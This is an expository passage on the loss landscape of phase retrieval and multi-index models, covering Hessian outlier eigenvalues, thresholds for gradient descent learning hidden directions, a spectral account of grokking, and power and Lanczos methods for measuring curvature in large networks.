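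The formula for the example weights, 2(3(w·x)² − y)/(a + y), suggests why this happens. At a random start, (w·x)² averages 1 whatever the target, so examples with target y have an average weight of 2(3 − y)/(a + y), which falls as y rises. Examples with large projections on w\* therefore have the lowest weights on average, which makes the loss curve less steeply upward, or more steeply downward, along w\* than along other directions. When w fits an example exactly, (w·x)² equals y and the weight is 4y/(a + y), which rises with y. Fitting the examples thus reverses the correlation between target and weight that produced the negative outlier.

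With few examples per dimension, w can fit many of them fairly well while remaining at right angles to w\*, and the outlier disappears during training. With more examples, this kind of fitting is harder, so larger errors remain and preserve some of the original correlation.

The BBP equations assume that each input is random apart from its projections on w and w\*. This may not hold once gradient descent has fitted w to those same inputs. Montanari and Wang treat this reuse of the data rigorously.

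### Why finite problems succeed with less data

In a finite problem, the overlap grows roughly as e^(ct)/√d while the negative curvature lasts, so it becomes appreciable after a time of about (log d)/(2c). A run can escape if this happens before the outlier sinks into the bulk. As d goes to infinity, the escape time grows without limit while the outlier's lifetime stays fixed for a given δ, so the outlier disappears before the run can escape. But log d grows so slowly that runs of practical size often escape in time.

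One of the simulated runs had an overlap of about 0.4 in absolute value by the time its loss reached the plateau. To get that far from a typical random start, the overlap must grow by a factor of 9 if d is 512, by a factor of 36 if d is 8,192, and by a factor of 400 if d is a million. At a constant rate c, the times needed are 2.2/c, 3.6/c and 6.0/c. A problem about 2,000 times larger therefore takes less than three times as long to escape. (In reality c changes as the outlier moves, but the comparison remains similar.)

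At an overlap of 0.4, that run still had a downward direction towards −w\*, which counts as a correct answer because of the sign symmetry. It later succeeded, even though the minima at zero overlap were stable at the same δ. So the early curvature only has to last long enough to move the run to a part of the landscape where escape is easier.

Simulations with random starts support this account. Bonnaire and his co-authors counted a run as successful if the absolute value of its final overlap was at least 0.99, and they lengthened the runs in proportion to log d because larger problems need more time. Runs succeeded well below δ = 6.55. Across dimensions from 256 to 8,192, the δ needed for a given success rate rose with log d. The success curves for different dimensions would be expected to cross at a common point if the threshold were fixed, but they did not. They attribute the success of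 Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' runs below the predicted 13.8 to the same slow drift.

The drift is a serious problem for measuring a threshold in simulations. Squaring the dimension only doubles the escape time, so any feasible increase in dimension barely brings the simulation closer to the limit. Even if the success rate looks stable between d = 1,000 and d = 2,000, the transition may still be far from its limiting position.

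### Blocking the early growth, or using it at once

One can remove the finite-size effect by preventing the overlap from growing. In the constrained runs, Bonnaire and his co-authors subtracted the component of w along w\* after every step, for 60,000 steps. The loss still fell to a plateau, but the overlap stayed at zero. They then lifted the constraint and let ordinary gradient descent continue. (This is possible only in an experiment, since it requires knowing w\*.)

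The success curves for different dimensions now came together at about δ = 5.5. This is direct evidence that early growth of the overlap had helped the unconstrained runs, because blocking it raised the amount of data needed. The threshold is still below the predicted 6.55. Reducing the step size tenfold raised it only to about 5.65, and doubling the length of the constrained phase made no difference, so neither choice explains the gap. Bonnaire and his co-authors suspect further finite-size effects.

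They repeated the test with a = 0.1, where the agreement was much better.

| Loss constant a | Initial Hessian informative above | Threshold states unstable above | Constrained runs succeed from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 6.55 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 4.65 | 4.5 |

Lowering a from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the amount of data needed for an informative initial Hessian, but it makes the threshold states unstable with less data. Random starts also succeeded earlier with a = 0.1. Choosing a loss because its initial Hessian has a low threshold can therefore make training harder. Likewise, the thresholds that Annesi and colleagues computed for wide students at initialization do not by themselves show how much data those students need in training.

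In the opposite experiment, Bonnaire and his co-authors used the outlier before it disappeared. They computed the Hessian at a random w and started gradient descent from its lowest eigenvector. With a = 1, these runs recovered w\* fully once δ exceeded about 2.14. Between 1.13 and 2.14 they ended with a partial overlap, trapped by minima that lie away from the equator. So for δ between 2.14 and 6.55, the initial curvature contains enough information to recover w\*. Descent from a random start still fails on large problems because it reaches a region where that information is no longer available before having time to use it.

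### Counting the minima and testing their stability

The late threshold of 6.55 relies on threshold states sampled in simulations. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) instead derives these states' properties from the loss function, by counting its minima and checking whether a typical one has a negative outlier eigenvalue.

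The count uses the Kac–Rice formula. A critical point is a place where the gradient is zero, and the expected number of them is

E[number] = ∫ p_w(0) · E[ |det H(w)| given ∇L(w) = 0 ] dw,

where the integral runs over the sphere and p_w(0) is the probability density of the gradient at the value zero. The determinant corrects for how quickly the gradient changes. In one dimension, a slope that changes rapidly passes through zero in a very short interval, so the density alone would undercount such points, and multiplying by the size of the second derivative makes up for this. To count only minima, or only points with a given loss and overlap, one restricts the average to points that meet those conditions.

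In high dimensions the expected number of such points behaves like e^(Σd), where Σ is called the complexity. If Σ is negative, this number goes to zero as d grows, and a large problem almost certainly has no such points. If Σ is positive, the number grows exponentially with d.

For a given overlap, the gradient and the Hessian depend on the projections w·x and w\*·x only through their joint distribution. Some distributions allow more critical points than others, but they are also less likely to arise from Gaussian inputs. Maillard and his co-authors find the distribution with the best trade-off by optimizing over a handful of numbers. The solution gives the complexity and, at a typical critical point, the joint distribution of predictions and targets and the bulk of the Hessian.

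This count does not detect single eigenvalues, because one eigenvalue among d does not affect the exponential growth rate. A saddle with one downward direction can therefore be counted as a minimum. As a partial remedy, Maillard and colleagues require that the loss not curve downward along w\* itself. Without this condition, the count at zero overlap stays positive for every finite δ, although other researchers have shown that the minima disappear at some finite δ. Even with the condition, the count misses a downward direction that is only partly aligned with w\*. The last step is therefore to put the typical distribution into the BBP equations and check for an outlier below zero.

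They did this mainly for a = 0.01. At zero overlap, the minima with the highest loss become unstable first, at δ = 2.76. The instability then spreads to the typical minima and finally, at δ = 4.39, to those with the lowest loss. Judged by the count alone, minima would survive until δ = 7.49. At δ = 6.5, for example, the complexity is about 0.007, which for d = 10,000 corresponds to roughly e^70 apparent minima. But a typical one has a negative outlier whose eigenvector correlates with w\*. Anyone who relied on the count would greatly overestimate how much data gradient descent needs.

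The analysis also covers states that already have some overlap with w\*. At an overlap of 0.4, no critical points of any kind remain once δ exceeds about 4.55, so a run cannot get stuck there. This fits the earlier observation that finite-size runs can succeed once they have moved away from the equator, although that was for a different value of a.

To test the theory, Maillard and colleagues ran gradient descent in 512 dimensions, again with a constrained phase of 60,000 steps. This time they held the overlap at a chosen value, not always zero, during that phase and then released it. They repeated each setting between 1,000 and 2,400 times with new data. The failed runs ended at losses inside the predicted band, close to the loss of the most numerous minima. At δ = 3.5 and δ = 4.5, the Hessian spectra at zero overlap matched the theory in both the bulk and the tails. The joint distribution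 of the model's predictions and their targets also matched. The predictions were close to the targets even though w had no overlap with w\*, so the failed runs had fitted the examples without learning the hidden direction.

For runs held at zero overlap, the transition from failure to success agreed well with the δ at which the typical minima become unstable. It was also consistent with the value of about 4.0 that Bonnaire and colleagues obtained for this loss from a finite-size analysis. Exponentially many of the counted minima still exist at that point, so success does not require them to disappear.

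With a positive starting overlap, the agreement was poorer, and gradient descent succeeded with less data than predicted. This is partly because failed runs drifted to a higher overlap before getting stuck. Using their final overlap in the comparison reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it.

Maillard and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining discrepancy. The first is finite size, because they used only one dimension, 512, and its effects are harder to control when the starting overlap is large. The second is that the Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of minima over all data sets, and a few unusual data sets with very many minima can dominate that average. They expect that a calculation for typical data sets would lower the predicted threshold and bring it closer to the simulations. The comparison also assumes that descent ends in the most numerous minima. The measured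 losses support this assumption, but deriving it would require knowing the size of each minimum's basin of attraction, which remains an open problem.

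## Predicting when a two-layer network learns a hidden direction

Montanari and Wang prove that the BBP equations still locate the outliers that matter after any fixed number of gradient steps on the same data, if one uses the right distribution of the example weights gᵢ. They also show how to compute that distribution for a given network, loss and step size. One can then predict, without training a network, the sample ratio at which an informative negative outlier appears.

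### The target and the network

The target may depend on several hidden directions:

y = h(q₁, …, q_k, ε), with qⱼ = wⱼ\*·x.

Here w₁\*, …, w_k\* are orthogonal unit vectors, ε is noise, and each input x is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. Statisticians call this a multi-index model. Phase retrieval is the case k = 1 with y = q₁². The network has m neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

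where σ is the activation function. Gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step and changes only the first-layer weights wⱼ, while the numbers aⱼ and bⱼ stay fixed. As before, n and d grow together at a fixed ratio δ. The number of hidden directions and the number of neurons do not grow.

Montanari and Wang assume that the first two derivatives of both the loss and the activation are bounded. The example weights are then bounded, so the bulk has an edge that an eigenvalue can cross. The theory also covers the squared loss if the targets and the activation itself are bounded.

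### Easy and hard directions

The target y = q₁ + q₂ + q₁q₂, for example, stays the same when q₁ and q₂ are swapped. Larger targets tend to come with a larger sum q₁ + q₂, so the average of yx over the examples points along w₁\* + w₂\*, and a single gradient step can pick up this direction. But for every input there is an equally likely one with the same target and sum and the opposite difference r = q₁ − q₂, so the average of r is zero even given y and the sum. These two values determine r² = (q₁ + q₂)² − 4q₁q₂ but not the sign of r. After the network has learned the sum, learning the difference is therefore still a version of phase retrieval.

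In Montanari and Wang's terms, the sum is an easy direction and the difference is a hard one. More generally, a group of hidden directions is hard if the input's projections onto them have mean zero conditional on the target and the input's projections onto all other hidden directions. The largest such group spans the hard subspace, and hidden directions orthogonal to it are easy. Conditioning on the other projections matters when y = q₁ + q₁q₂, for example. The target is uncorrelated with q₂, but q₁ and y together determine q₂, including its sign, so both directions are easy.

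Papers define "easy" and "hard" differently. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, sort directions into trivial, easy and hard. Their trivial directions need only one step of approximate message passing at any δ, which is close to what Montanari and Wang call easy. Montanari and Wang call the hidden vector of phase retrieval hard, but Troiani and colleagues call it easy because an efficient algorithm finds it once δ passes a finite threshold.

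### Why a few gradient steps are not enough

The gradient for a neuron is the average of Fx over the examples, where x is the input and F is a factor that depends on the target and the network's responses to x. Its component along a hard direction is the average of Fq, where q is the projection of x on that direction. At a random start, the weights overlap with the hard direction by only about 1/√d, so F contains almost no information about q beyond what the target and the easy projections provide. Given the target and those projections, q averages zero, and so does Fq. The first step therefore leaves the overlap near zero, and the same argument applies to later steps.

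By this induction, the overlap with every hard direction tends to zero as d grows, for any fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang's result also covers any estimate that combines the successive weight vectors coordinate by coordinate, so such postprocessing does not help. At finite d, however, a small overlap remains, and it can grow over about log d steps.

In this first stage, the network learns the easy directions and, at any finite δ, also fits accidental features of the training examples. Phase retrieval has no easy directions, so the network only overfits during this stage.

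### How the network responds to its own training data

The Hessian at the end of this stage depends on how the network responds to the examples it has trained on. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets, reduces the problem of describing that response to following one typical example through training. Montanari and Wang use a theorem from *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (Celentano, Cheng and Montanari, 2021).

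After the first gradient step, a neuron's response w·x is Gaussian for a new input x but not for a training input xᵢ, because the step added −(η/n)Fᵢxᵢ to w. Here η is the step size and Fᵢ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to w·xᵢ. Since |xᵢ|² is close to d, the added term shifts the response to xᵢ by about −ηFᵢ/δ. With η = 1.5 and δ = 6, the shift is about −Fᵢ/4, and it does not shrink as n and d grow.

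Later steps pass these contributions on, and the theory collects them in a memory term:

V(t) = W(t) − (η/δ) Σ R(t, τ) F(τ), summed over the earlier steps τ.

V(t) is the network's response to a typical training example at step t. W(t) is a Gaussian variable, the response the network would give if that example had been left out of training. R(t, τ) measures how much of a small change to the weights at step τ remains at step t. A companion equation describes a typical coordinate of the weights. The correlations of W and the values of R are averages over earlier steps, so one can solve the equations forward in time. The amount of computation depends on the number of neurons and steps, not on n or d.

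For one neuron with a = 1, the example weight in the Hessian is

g = ℓ″σ′² + ℓ′σ″,

evaluated at the response V(t) and the target y. The joint distribution of V(t) and y therefore gives the distribution of g.

With m neurons, the Hessian has m² blocks of size d × d. The part that depends on the remaining errors is zero outside the diagonal blocks, because no term of the output contains the weights of two different neurons. The Gauss–Newton part couples the neurons, but for a convex loss it cannot lower any eigenvalue. If we multiply the Hessian by m, the Gauss–Newton part adds at most order 1/m along directions that involve a single neuron. In a wide network, the lowest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is therefore within order 1/m of the lowest eigenvalue among the diagonal blocks of the error-dependent part. The weight in each of these blocks is g = ℓ′σ″, up to the factor aⱼ.

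### What data reuse leaves random

The weights gᵢ are hard to handle because they depend on the inputs through more than a few projections. Every input has influenced w, and w determines every gᵢ. Computing the Hessian on fresh data would avoid this difficulty, but it would also remove the effects of fitting, which can determine whether an informative outlier exists.

Montanari and Wang handle the reuse of the inputs by Gaussian conditioning. The inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X. Gradient descent uses X only to compute the responses, which are products of X with weight vectors, and the gradients, which are products of its transpose with vectors of loss derivatives. With one neuron and one hidden direction, ten steps involve 12 weight vectors, including w\*, and 10 vectors of loss derivatives. If one knows the products of a Gaussian matrix with a few vectors, the rest of the matrix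 is still Gaussian and independent of what one knows. So even after training, X equals a known low-rank part plus an almost entirely fresh random matrix.

If we substitute this into the Hessian, the fresh part produces the bulk. The known part adds a matrix whose rank depends on the number of steps, neurons and hidden directions, but not on n or d. Adding this matrix can push a few eigenvalues out of the bulk but cannot change the bulk's limiting shape. So the bulk obeys the same equation as when the weights are independent of the data, except that g now has its distribution after t steps.

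The outliers come from the low-rank part. They can be found by solving for the values z at which the determinant of a small matrix is zero. In the ten-step example this matrix has 24 rows, regardless of d. In the limit it splits into two independent blocks, because the hard projections are uncorrelated with everything gradient descent has computed. For a single hard direction, one block gives the same outlier equation and overlap formula as for a w chosen independently of the data, with the projection q on the hard direction replacing the projection on w\*. A solution z counts only if it lies below both the bulk edge and zero. With several hard directions, a matrix of products of their projections replaces q², and several informative outliers can appear.

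The other block can also produce outliers, but their eigenvectors have no overlap with the hard directions in the limit. An isolated negative eigenvalue is therefore not by itself evidence that the network is about to learn a hard direction.

If δ is below the threshold, the eigenvectors for any fixed number of the lowest eigenvalues have no overlap with the hard directions. A separate theorem covers late times and assumes that the responses V(t) converge as t grows. In a wide network, each neuron's block has its own threshold. The lowest is the predicted threshold for the network, because one informative direction is enough to start the escape.

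### Computing a threshold

For phase retrieval with one neuron, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Fix the activation, loss, step size and distribution of the starting weights, and choose a trial value of δ.
2. Draw a large sample of typical examples and run the mean-field equations forward to step t. Montanari and Wang used 900,000 samples.
3. Compute g for each sample from its response and target.
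4. Solve the bulk equation for the lower edge.
5. Evaluate the difference between the two sides of the outlier equation, E[gq²/(1 − γgG)] − z, at the edge, or at zero if the edge is positive. This quantity falls as z rises, so a solution exists further down only if it is negative there.
6. Repeat with other values of δ, halving the interval each time, until the threshold is precise enough.
7. Do the same for later steps and extrapolate to large t.

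For numerical stability, Montanari and Wang counted an outlier only if it lay at least 0.01 below the edge. Because the gap opens slowly just past a continuous threshold, this rule makes their threshold estimates slightly too high.

They used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so that large targets cannot produce unbounded weights. They tested two activations. The first was GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers. The second, which they call Quad, is 9(1 − e^(−u²/9)), which is close to u² for small u and levels off at 9. They initialized the weights as a random unit vector.

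| Activation | Threshold at the start | After 10 steps | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| Quad | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Both thresholds rise during training, as they did with the normalized loss, so a threshold computed at initialization is again too low. With GeLU at δ = 5, the initial Hessian has an informative outlier that disappears within the first ten steps.

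### Simulations of the threshold

Montanari and Wang trained single neurons in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions, with 60 runs for each combination of d and δ. Every run had a new hidden vector, new starting weights and new data. They counted a run as a success if its overlap ended at 0.5 or more in absolute value. The success rate jumped from near zero to near one around δ = 6 for GeLU and δ = 3.6 for Quad, close to the predictions, and the typical final overlap jumped from about 0 to about 1. (A GeLU neuron cannot actually represent the target q², because its output is close to zero for most negative inputs. It can still find the right direction.)

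The agreement is good evidence for the predicted thresholds, but not for their exact values. Finite runs can succeed below the limiting threshold by using the early outlier before it disappears, as in the earlier simulations of phase retrieval, and this lowers the measured transition. These runs also stopped after at most 1,000 steps, and sooner if the overlap had changed by less than 0.01 over 500 steps, so some slow runs just above the threshold may have counted as failures, which would raise the measured transition. The simulations provide only a weak test of how the transition moves with dimension, because log d grows by only about 20% between d = 1,000 and d = 4,000.

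### A spectral account of grokking

The two stages of training offer an explanation of grokking. In the first stage, the network fits its training examples without learning the hard direction, so the training loss falls while the test loss stays high. If δ is above the threshold, the Hessian then has a downward direction that overlaps with the hard one. As the weights move along this downward direction, their overlap with the hard direction grows exponentially, and the test loss falls once that overlap is large enough to see.

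Montanari and Wang followed this in runs with a GeLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions and a step size of 0.5. At δ = 5 the overlap stayed near zero throughout. At δ = 10 the neuron learned the direction after about 300 steps, and at δ = 15 after about 100. At δ = 50 it learned quickly, and the gap between training and test loss was negligible. (The predicted threshold depends on the step size, so the value of 6.0, which goes with simulations at 1.5, is only a guide here.)

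These times give a rough estimate of the curvature. A typical starting overlap in 5,000 dimensions is about 0.014, so it must grow about 70-fold to reach 1. At a constant exponential rate, with steps of size 0.5, that growth would require a curvature of only about −0.03 over 300 steps, or about −0.09 over 100 steps. The delay lengthens near the threshold because the outlier there has barely dropped below zero. Far above the threshold, the many examples leave little room for overfitting, so the test loss never lags far behind the training loss.

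The pattern also appeared with Quad at δ = 10 and with ReLU at δ = 17.5. The theorems do not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the mechanism does not seem to need the smoothness they assume.

Grokking can also occur without a negative outlier eigenvalue in the Hessian. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear model trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The model fits its training data early but generalizes badly for a long time before it generalizes well. Changing the training settings can lengthen or remove this delay. The Hessian stays constant during training and has no negative eigenvalues.

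A network can also learn the right feature without immediately performing well on test data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model with one planted feature and many nuisance inputs. Even when the feature's coefficient approaches its desired value, leftover contributions from the nuisance inputs can delay or prevent reaching a given test accuracy. A test of the spectral account should therefore track the overlap directly rather than infer it from the test loss.

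### Why gradient descent needs more data than the best method

The predicted thresholds of 6.0 and 3.6 are far above ½, the ratio at which the best spectral method begins to find the hidden direction. Montanari and Wang explain the gap by treating gradient descent as a two-stage spectral method. The first few steps determine a weight for each example, and the lowest eigenvector of the resulting Hessian then gives the hidden direction. These weights depend on the activation, loss, step size and starting point, and are generally not the optimal ones that a designer of spectral methods would choose.

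Very small starting weights show this most clearly. If the activation is quadratic near zero, as Quad is, the gradient stays negligible for any fixed number of steps, and descent repeatedly multiplies the weights by nearly the same matrix, which depends on the Hessian at w = 0. With the Huber loss, each example's weight in that Hessian is proportional to −min(y, 1). Putting these example weights into the two threshold conditions for an outlier gives δ ≈ 2.1. This is well below the 3.6 for network weights that start at unit length, so the starting size matters, but it is still about four times the optimum. The example weights are the same for all targets above 1, and they never give small targets the positive curvature that the optimal method uses. Mondelli and Montanari point out that a poor choice of example weights also limits any method that starts from the spectral estimate, since the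 method can only refine a direction that the estimate has already found.

*Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Chen, Shen and Xu, 2026) shows that the obstacle is not the random start, from which gradient descent must amplify a tiny overlap. Approximate message passing, like gradient descent, repeatedly multiplies by the data matrix and its transpose, but at each step it subtracts a correction that cancels the memory term, the influence of each example on its own response. It also uses the best nonlinear function of the responses and targets. Starting from a random vector, it multiplies a small overlap by about √(2δ) per step, apart from noise. This factor exceeds 1 exactly when δ is above ½, and the overlap then becomes appreciable within order log n steps. At δ = 2, the overlap doubles with every step, while a GeLU neuron at the same ratio should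 learn nothing.

For targets with several hidden directions, the benchmark was uncertain when Montanari and Wang wrote. Earlier work had derived a threshold for message passing that starts with a vanishingly small hint about the hidden directions, and nobody had proved in general that an algorithm could reach it without the hint. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, prove that a spectral method does. If C(y) is the matrix of average products qᵢqⱼ given the target, and I the identity matrix, the threshold δ satisfies

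1/δ = ‖E[(C(y) − I) ⊗ (C(y) − I)]‖,

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, and the bars denote the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. With one hidden direction, this reduces to the threshold for optimal weights given earlier. The optimal method gives each example a matrix of weights instead of a single number. In a wide network's Hessian, each neuron's block has only one number per example. Such a network may therefore fall short of the optimum for some targets even if its loss and activation are well chosen.

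### From the spectrum to the learning itself

The spectral threshold is proved, but it is still a hypothesis that gradient descent learns the hard direction above the threshold and fails below it. In the proofs, n and d go to infinity while the number of steps t stays fixed, and t grows only afterwards. The number of steps needed to learn a hard direction grows like log d, so the theorems do not cover it. Montanari and Wang expect gradient descent at that stage to behave as if it were leaving a saddle whose Hessian has the spectrum they computed. The simulations support this, but a proof would have to track small deviations from the mean-field path until they become large.

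The closest rigorous support comes from Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*. They study a single neuron that learns a target with the same activation as its own. For a truncated quadratic activation and a loss that rewards correlation between output and target, they prove that the Hessian undergoes a BBP transition at a finite sample ratio all along the path of gradient descent, so the run ends with a nonzero overlap. For the squared loss and small starting weights, they also prove exact recovery with order d examples and order log d steps.

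The first result depends on truncation. With the plain quadratic activation and the same correlation loss, the final overlap tends to zero whenever n grows more slowly than d log d. The unbounded targets then dominate the spectrum, as in the earlier examples of a bulk without an edge. Kovačević and colleagues confirm, in a related model, that informative curvature can guide a run all the way to the hidden direction. But they do not compute the constants in their sample sizes, so they cannot confirm a threshold such as 3.6.

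*Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) develops a way to follow gradient descent until it converges or diverges. One application is phase retrieval from a random start. The method requires far more examples than dimensions, whereas the thresholds here are for a fixed ratio between the two.

The theorems on outliers also leave out networks of intermediate width. They apply to one neuron or to a very large number, because with a few neurons the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian still couples the blocks. Montanari and Wang ran simulations that suggest width matters in this range. With GeLU and five neurons, the transition came near δ = 3.5 instead of 6. They could not determine whether this value keeps falling in wider networks. When they increased the width and the dimension together, with one neuron for every 100 dimensions, the transition moved to a slightly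 larger δ.

Most networks also train on small batches of examples rather than the whole set. Fan and Wang (2026) study this case for the same kind of target in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*. They report that earlier work, which used each example only once, found behaviour similar to full gradient descent, apart from extra diffusion near critical points. But they warn that reusing examples changes the dynamics significantly, so the full-batch threshold may not carry over. The assumption of Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction is even less realistic. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and how these directions interact with the hidden directions in the target remains an open problem.

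## Measuring outliers in a real network

A network with 150 million weights has a Hessian with more than 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Standard algorithms can still measure its extreme eigenvalues because they need only the products of the Hessian with a series of vectors. It is harder to choose which matrix to measure and to decide whether an extreme eigenvalue is an outlier.

### Choosing the matrix

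The theory of negative outliers concerns the training loss, computed on the examples the network has fitted. Fresh examples give a different Hessian. In phase retrieval, weights that have fitted the training data without learning the hidden direction do no better than random weights on fresh data. The Hessian on fresh data can therefore still have the informative outlier present at random initialization, even after that outlier has disappeared from the Hessian of the training loss. The difference should be much smaller for a language model that sees each text only once.

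The Gauss–Newton part is easier to analyse than the full Hessian, but it has no negative eigenvalues, so it hides every negative outlier.

Measuring one layer at a time saves memory but ignores how layers interact. In the two-weight network with output w₁w₂, the Hessian at the origin has zeros on its diagonal, so each weight on its own has zero curvature. The loss curves downward only when both weights move together. In general, the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian lie within the range of the full Hessian's eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue in one layer therefore proves that the full Hessian has one too, but the full Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue even when no single layer does.

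Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured how much the coupling between layers contributes to the Hessian of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, with and without the coupling. Leaving it out gave an average relative error of 0.94, and the cosine between the two results was 0.31. This is a severe test, because most of a random vector's length lies outside any one layer. It does not show how much the eigenvector of a particular outlier depends on the coupling.

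The last choice is whether to rescale the Hessian to match the optimizer. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. The preconditioned Hessian is P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors. It determines which step sizes are stable under Adam. The thresholds computed for plain gradient descent apply to the raw Hessian.

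Preconditioning can greatly change the sizes of the negative eigenvalues, but not their number. For example, a weight that almost never receives a gradient can have a divisor of 10⁻⁸, which turns a raw curvature of −10⁻⁶ into −100. A weight with a divisor of 10⁻³ would need a raw curvature of −0.1 to reach the same value.

### Multiplying the Hessian by a vector

For a fixed vector v, the slope ∇L·v is a single number that depends on the weights, and its gradient is Hv. Automatic differentiation can therefore compute Hv without forming H, using roughly as much computation as two backward passes, as Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues note in *Taming Curvature* (2026). For the preconditioned Hessian, one multiplies v by P^(−1/2) before this step and multiplies the result by P^(−1/2) afterward.

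In large models the method often fails for a practical reason. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out that fast attention code typically lacks the second derivatives it requires. The alternative is to compare two ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε.

The step ε must be neither too large nor too small. In the two-weight network, this formula gives a curvature of −1 + ε²/2 at the origin along (1, 1)/√2, where the true value is −1. The estimate is −0.995 with ε = 0.1, but −0.5 with ε = 1. If ε is very small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference.

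Granziol and Juarev derive a best step of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for single-precision arithmetic and a unit vector v. In their tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, isolated outliers appeared for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and it is safer to try several steps and look for a range where the spectrum stays the same.

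### One extreme eigenvalue: power iteration

Power iteration starts from a random unit vector v, repeatedly replaces it with Hv/|Hv|, and estimates the eigenvalue as vᵀHv. Multiplying by H scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so v turns towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue, λ₁, is largest in absolute value. Relative to that component, the others shrink by a factor of about |λ₂/λ₁| per step, where λ₂ is the next largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Just past a BBP threshold, this ratio is close to 1, so convergence is slow.

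During training, the iteration can start from the previous step's eigenvector. Ramasinghe and colleagues computed exact Hessians for a four-layer transformer and found that the top eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians per training step. Five Hessian-vector products per step were then enough for an accurate estimate. Their analysis assumes that the top two eigenvalues stay apart. If another eigenvalue overtakes the top one, the iteration may stay near the old eigenvector for a while, so an occasional random restart is a useful check.

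To find the lowest eigenvalue, one can apply the same method to H − cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is at least the largest eigenvalue of H. The lowest eigenvalue of H then corresponds to the eigenvalue of H − cI with the largest absolute value. This is very slow if the positive eigenvalues of H are much larger than the negative ones. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports typical largest and smallest eigenvalues of about 2.8 and −0.005 on a learning plateau. If c is 2.8 and the bulk lies near zero, each step multiplies the bulk's component, relative to that of the lowest eigenvector, by about 2.800/2.805, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 2,600 steps. The study used 50 power iterations, which with this shift would reduce the bulk's relative component by less than 10%. The study's negative estimate is still good evidence of downward curvature, because vᵀHv is never below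 the lowest eigenvalue, but the true minimum could be considerably lower.

If only a few positive eigenvalues are large, one can find them first and subtract their contributions from the matrix, but this is impractical when there are thousands.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, address a different difficulty, the noise of small batches. They repeat the update

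x ← x − η(H_B + cI)x,

with a fresh batch B at each step, so that on average x follows the Hessian of the whole data set. If c is too small to cancel the most negative eigenvalue, x grows exponentially. Otherwise its average stays bounded. By halving the interval for c, they find the value at which growth stops, which is the size of the most negative eigenvalue. The method avoids the bias of a single batch but not the slowness. Stability limits η to about 1/λ₁, so in the plateau example x would grow by at most 0.18% per step.

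### Several eigenvalues: Lanczos iteration

Power iteration discards every vector except the last. Lanczos iteration combines all of them, which gives estimates at both ends of the spectrum from far fewer products:

```
q[1] = random unit vector
for j = 1 to m:
    z = H q[j]
    a[j] = q[j]·z
    subtract from z its components along q[1], ..., q[j]; repeat once
    b[j] = |z|
    q[j+1] = z / b[j]
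T = m × m matrix with a on the diagonal and b[1..m-1] beside it
find the eigenvalues θ[k] and unit eigenvectors u[k] of T
```

The m numbers θₖ, called Ritz values, estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues. The corresponding eigenvector estimate is the sum of the vectors qⱼ weighted by the entries of uₖ. The distance from θₖ to the nearest true eigenvalue is at most bₘ times the absolute value of the last entry of uₖ, which gives an error bound without extra computation. The weight ωₖ is the squared first entry of uₖ. If p is the number of network weights, pωₖ estimates how many eigenvalues θₖ represents.

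An example matrix has 100 eigenvalues. One is 10, one is −1, and the other 98 form the bulk, with 49 at 0.5 and 49 at −0.5. The starting vector has equal components along all the eigenvectors. The table gives the Ritz values after each step, with the estimated number of eigenvalues in brackets.

| Steps | Ritz values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 (100) |
| 2 | 7.99 (2.0), −0.07 (98.0) |
| 3 | 10.00 (1.0), 0.49 (50.1), −0.52 (48.9) |
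| 4 | 10 (1), 0.5 (49), −0.5 (49), −1 (1) |

After three steps, the positive outlier is almost exact, but the negative outlier is still missing. The lowest Ritz value represents about half the bulk. Its error bound is 0.11, so it correctly indicates an eigenvalue near −0.5 but does not rule out another one further down. The fourth step finds the negative outlier. Shifted power iteration would need about 90 steps to isolate the same eigenvector. (Lanczos finishes in four steps because the matrix has only four distinct eigenvalues. A real bulk takes longer.)

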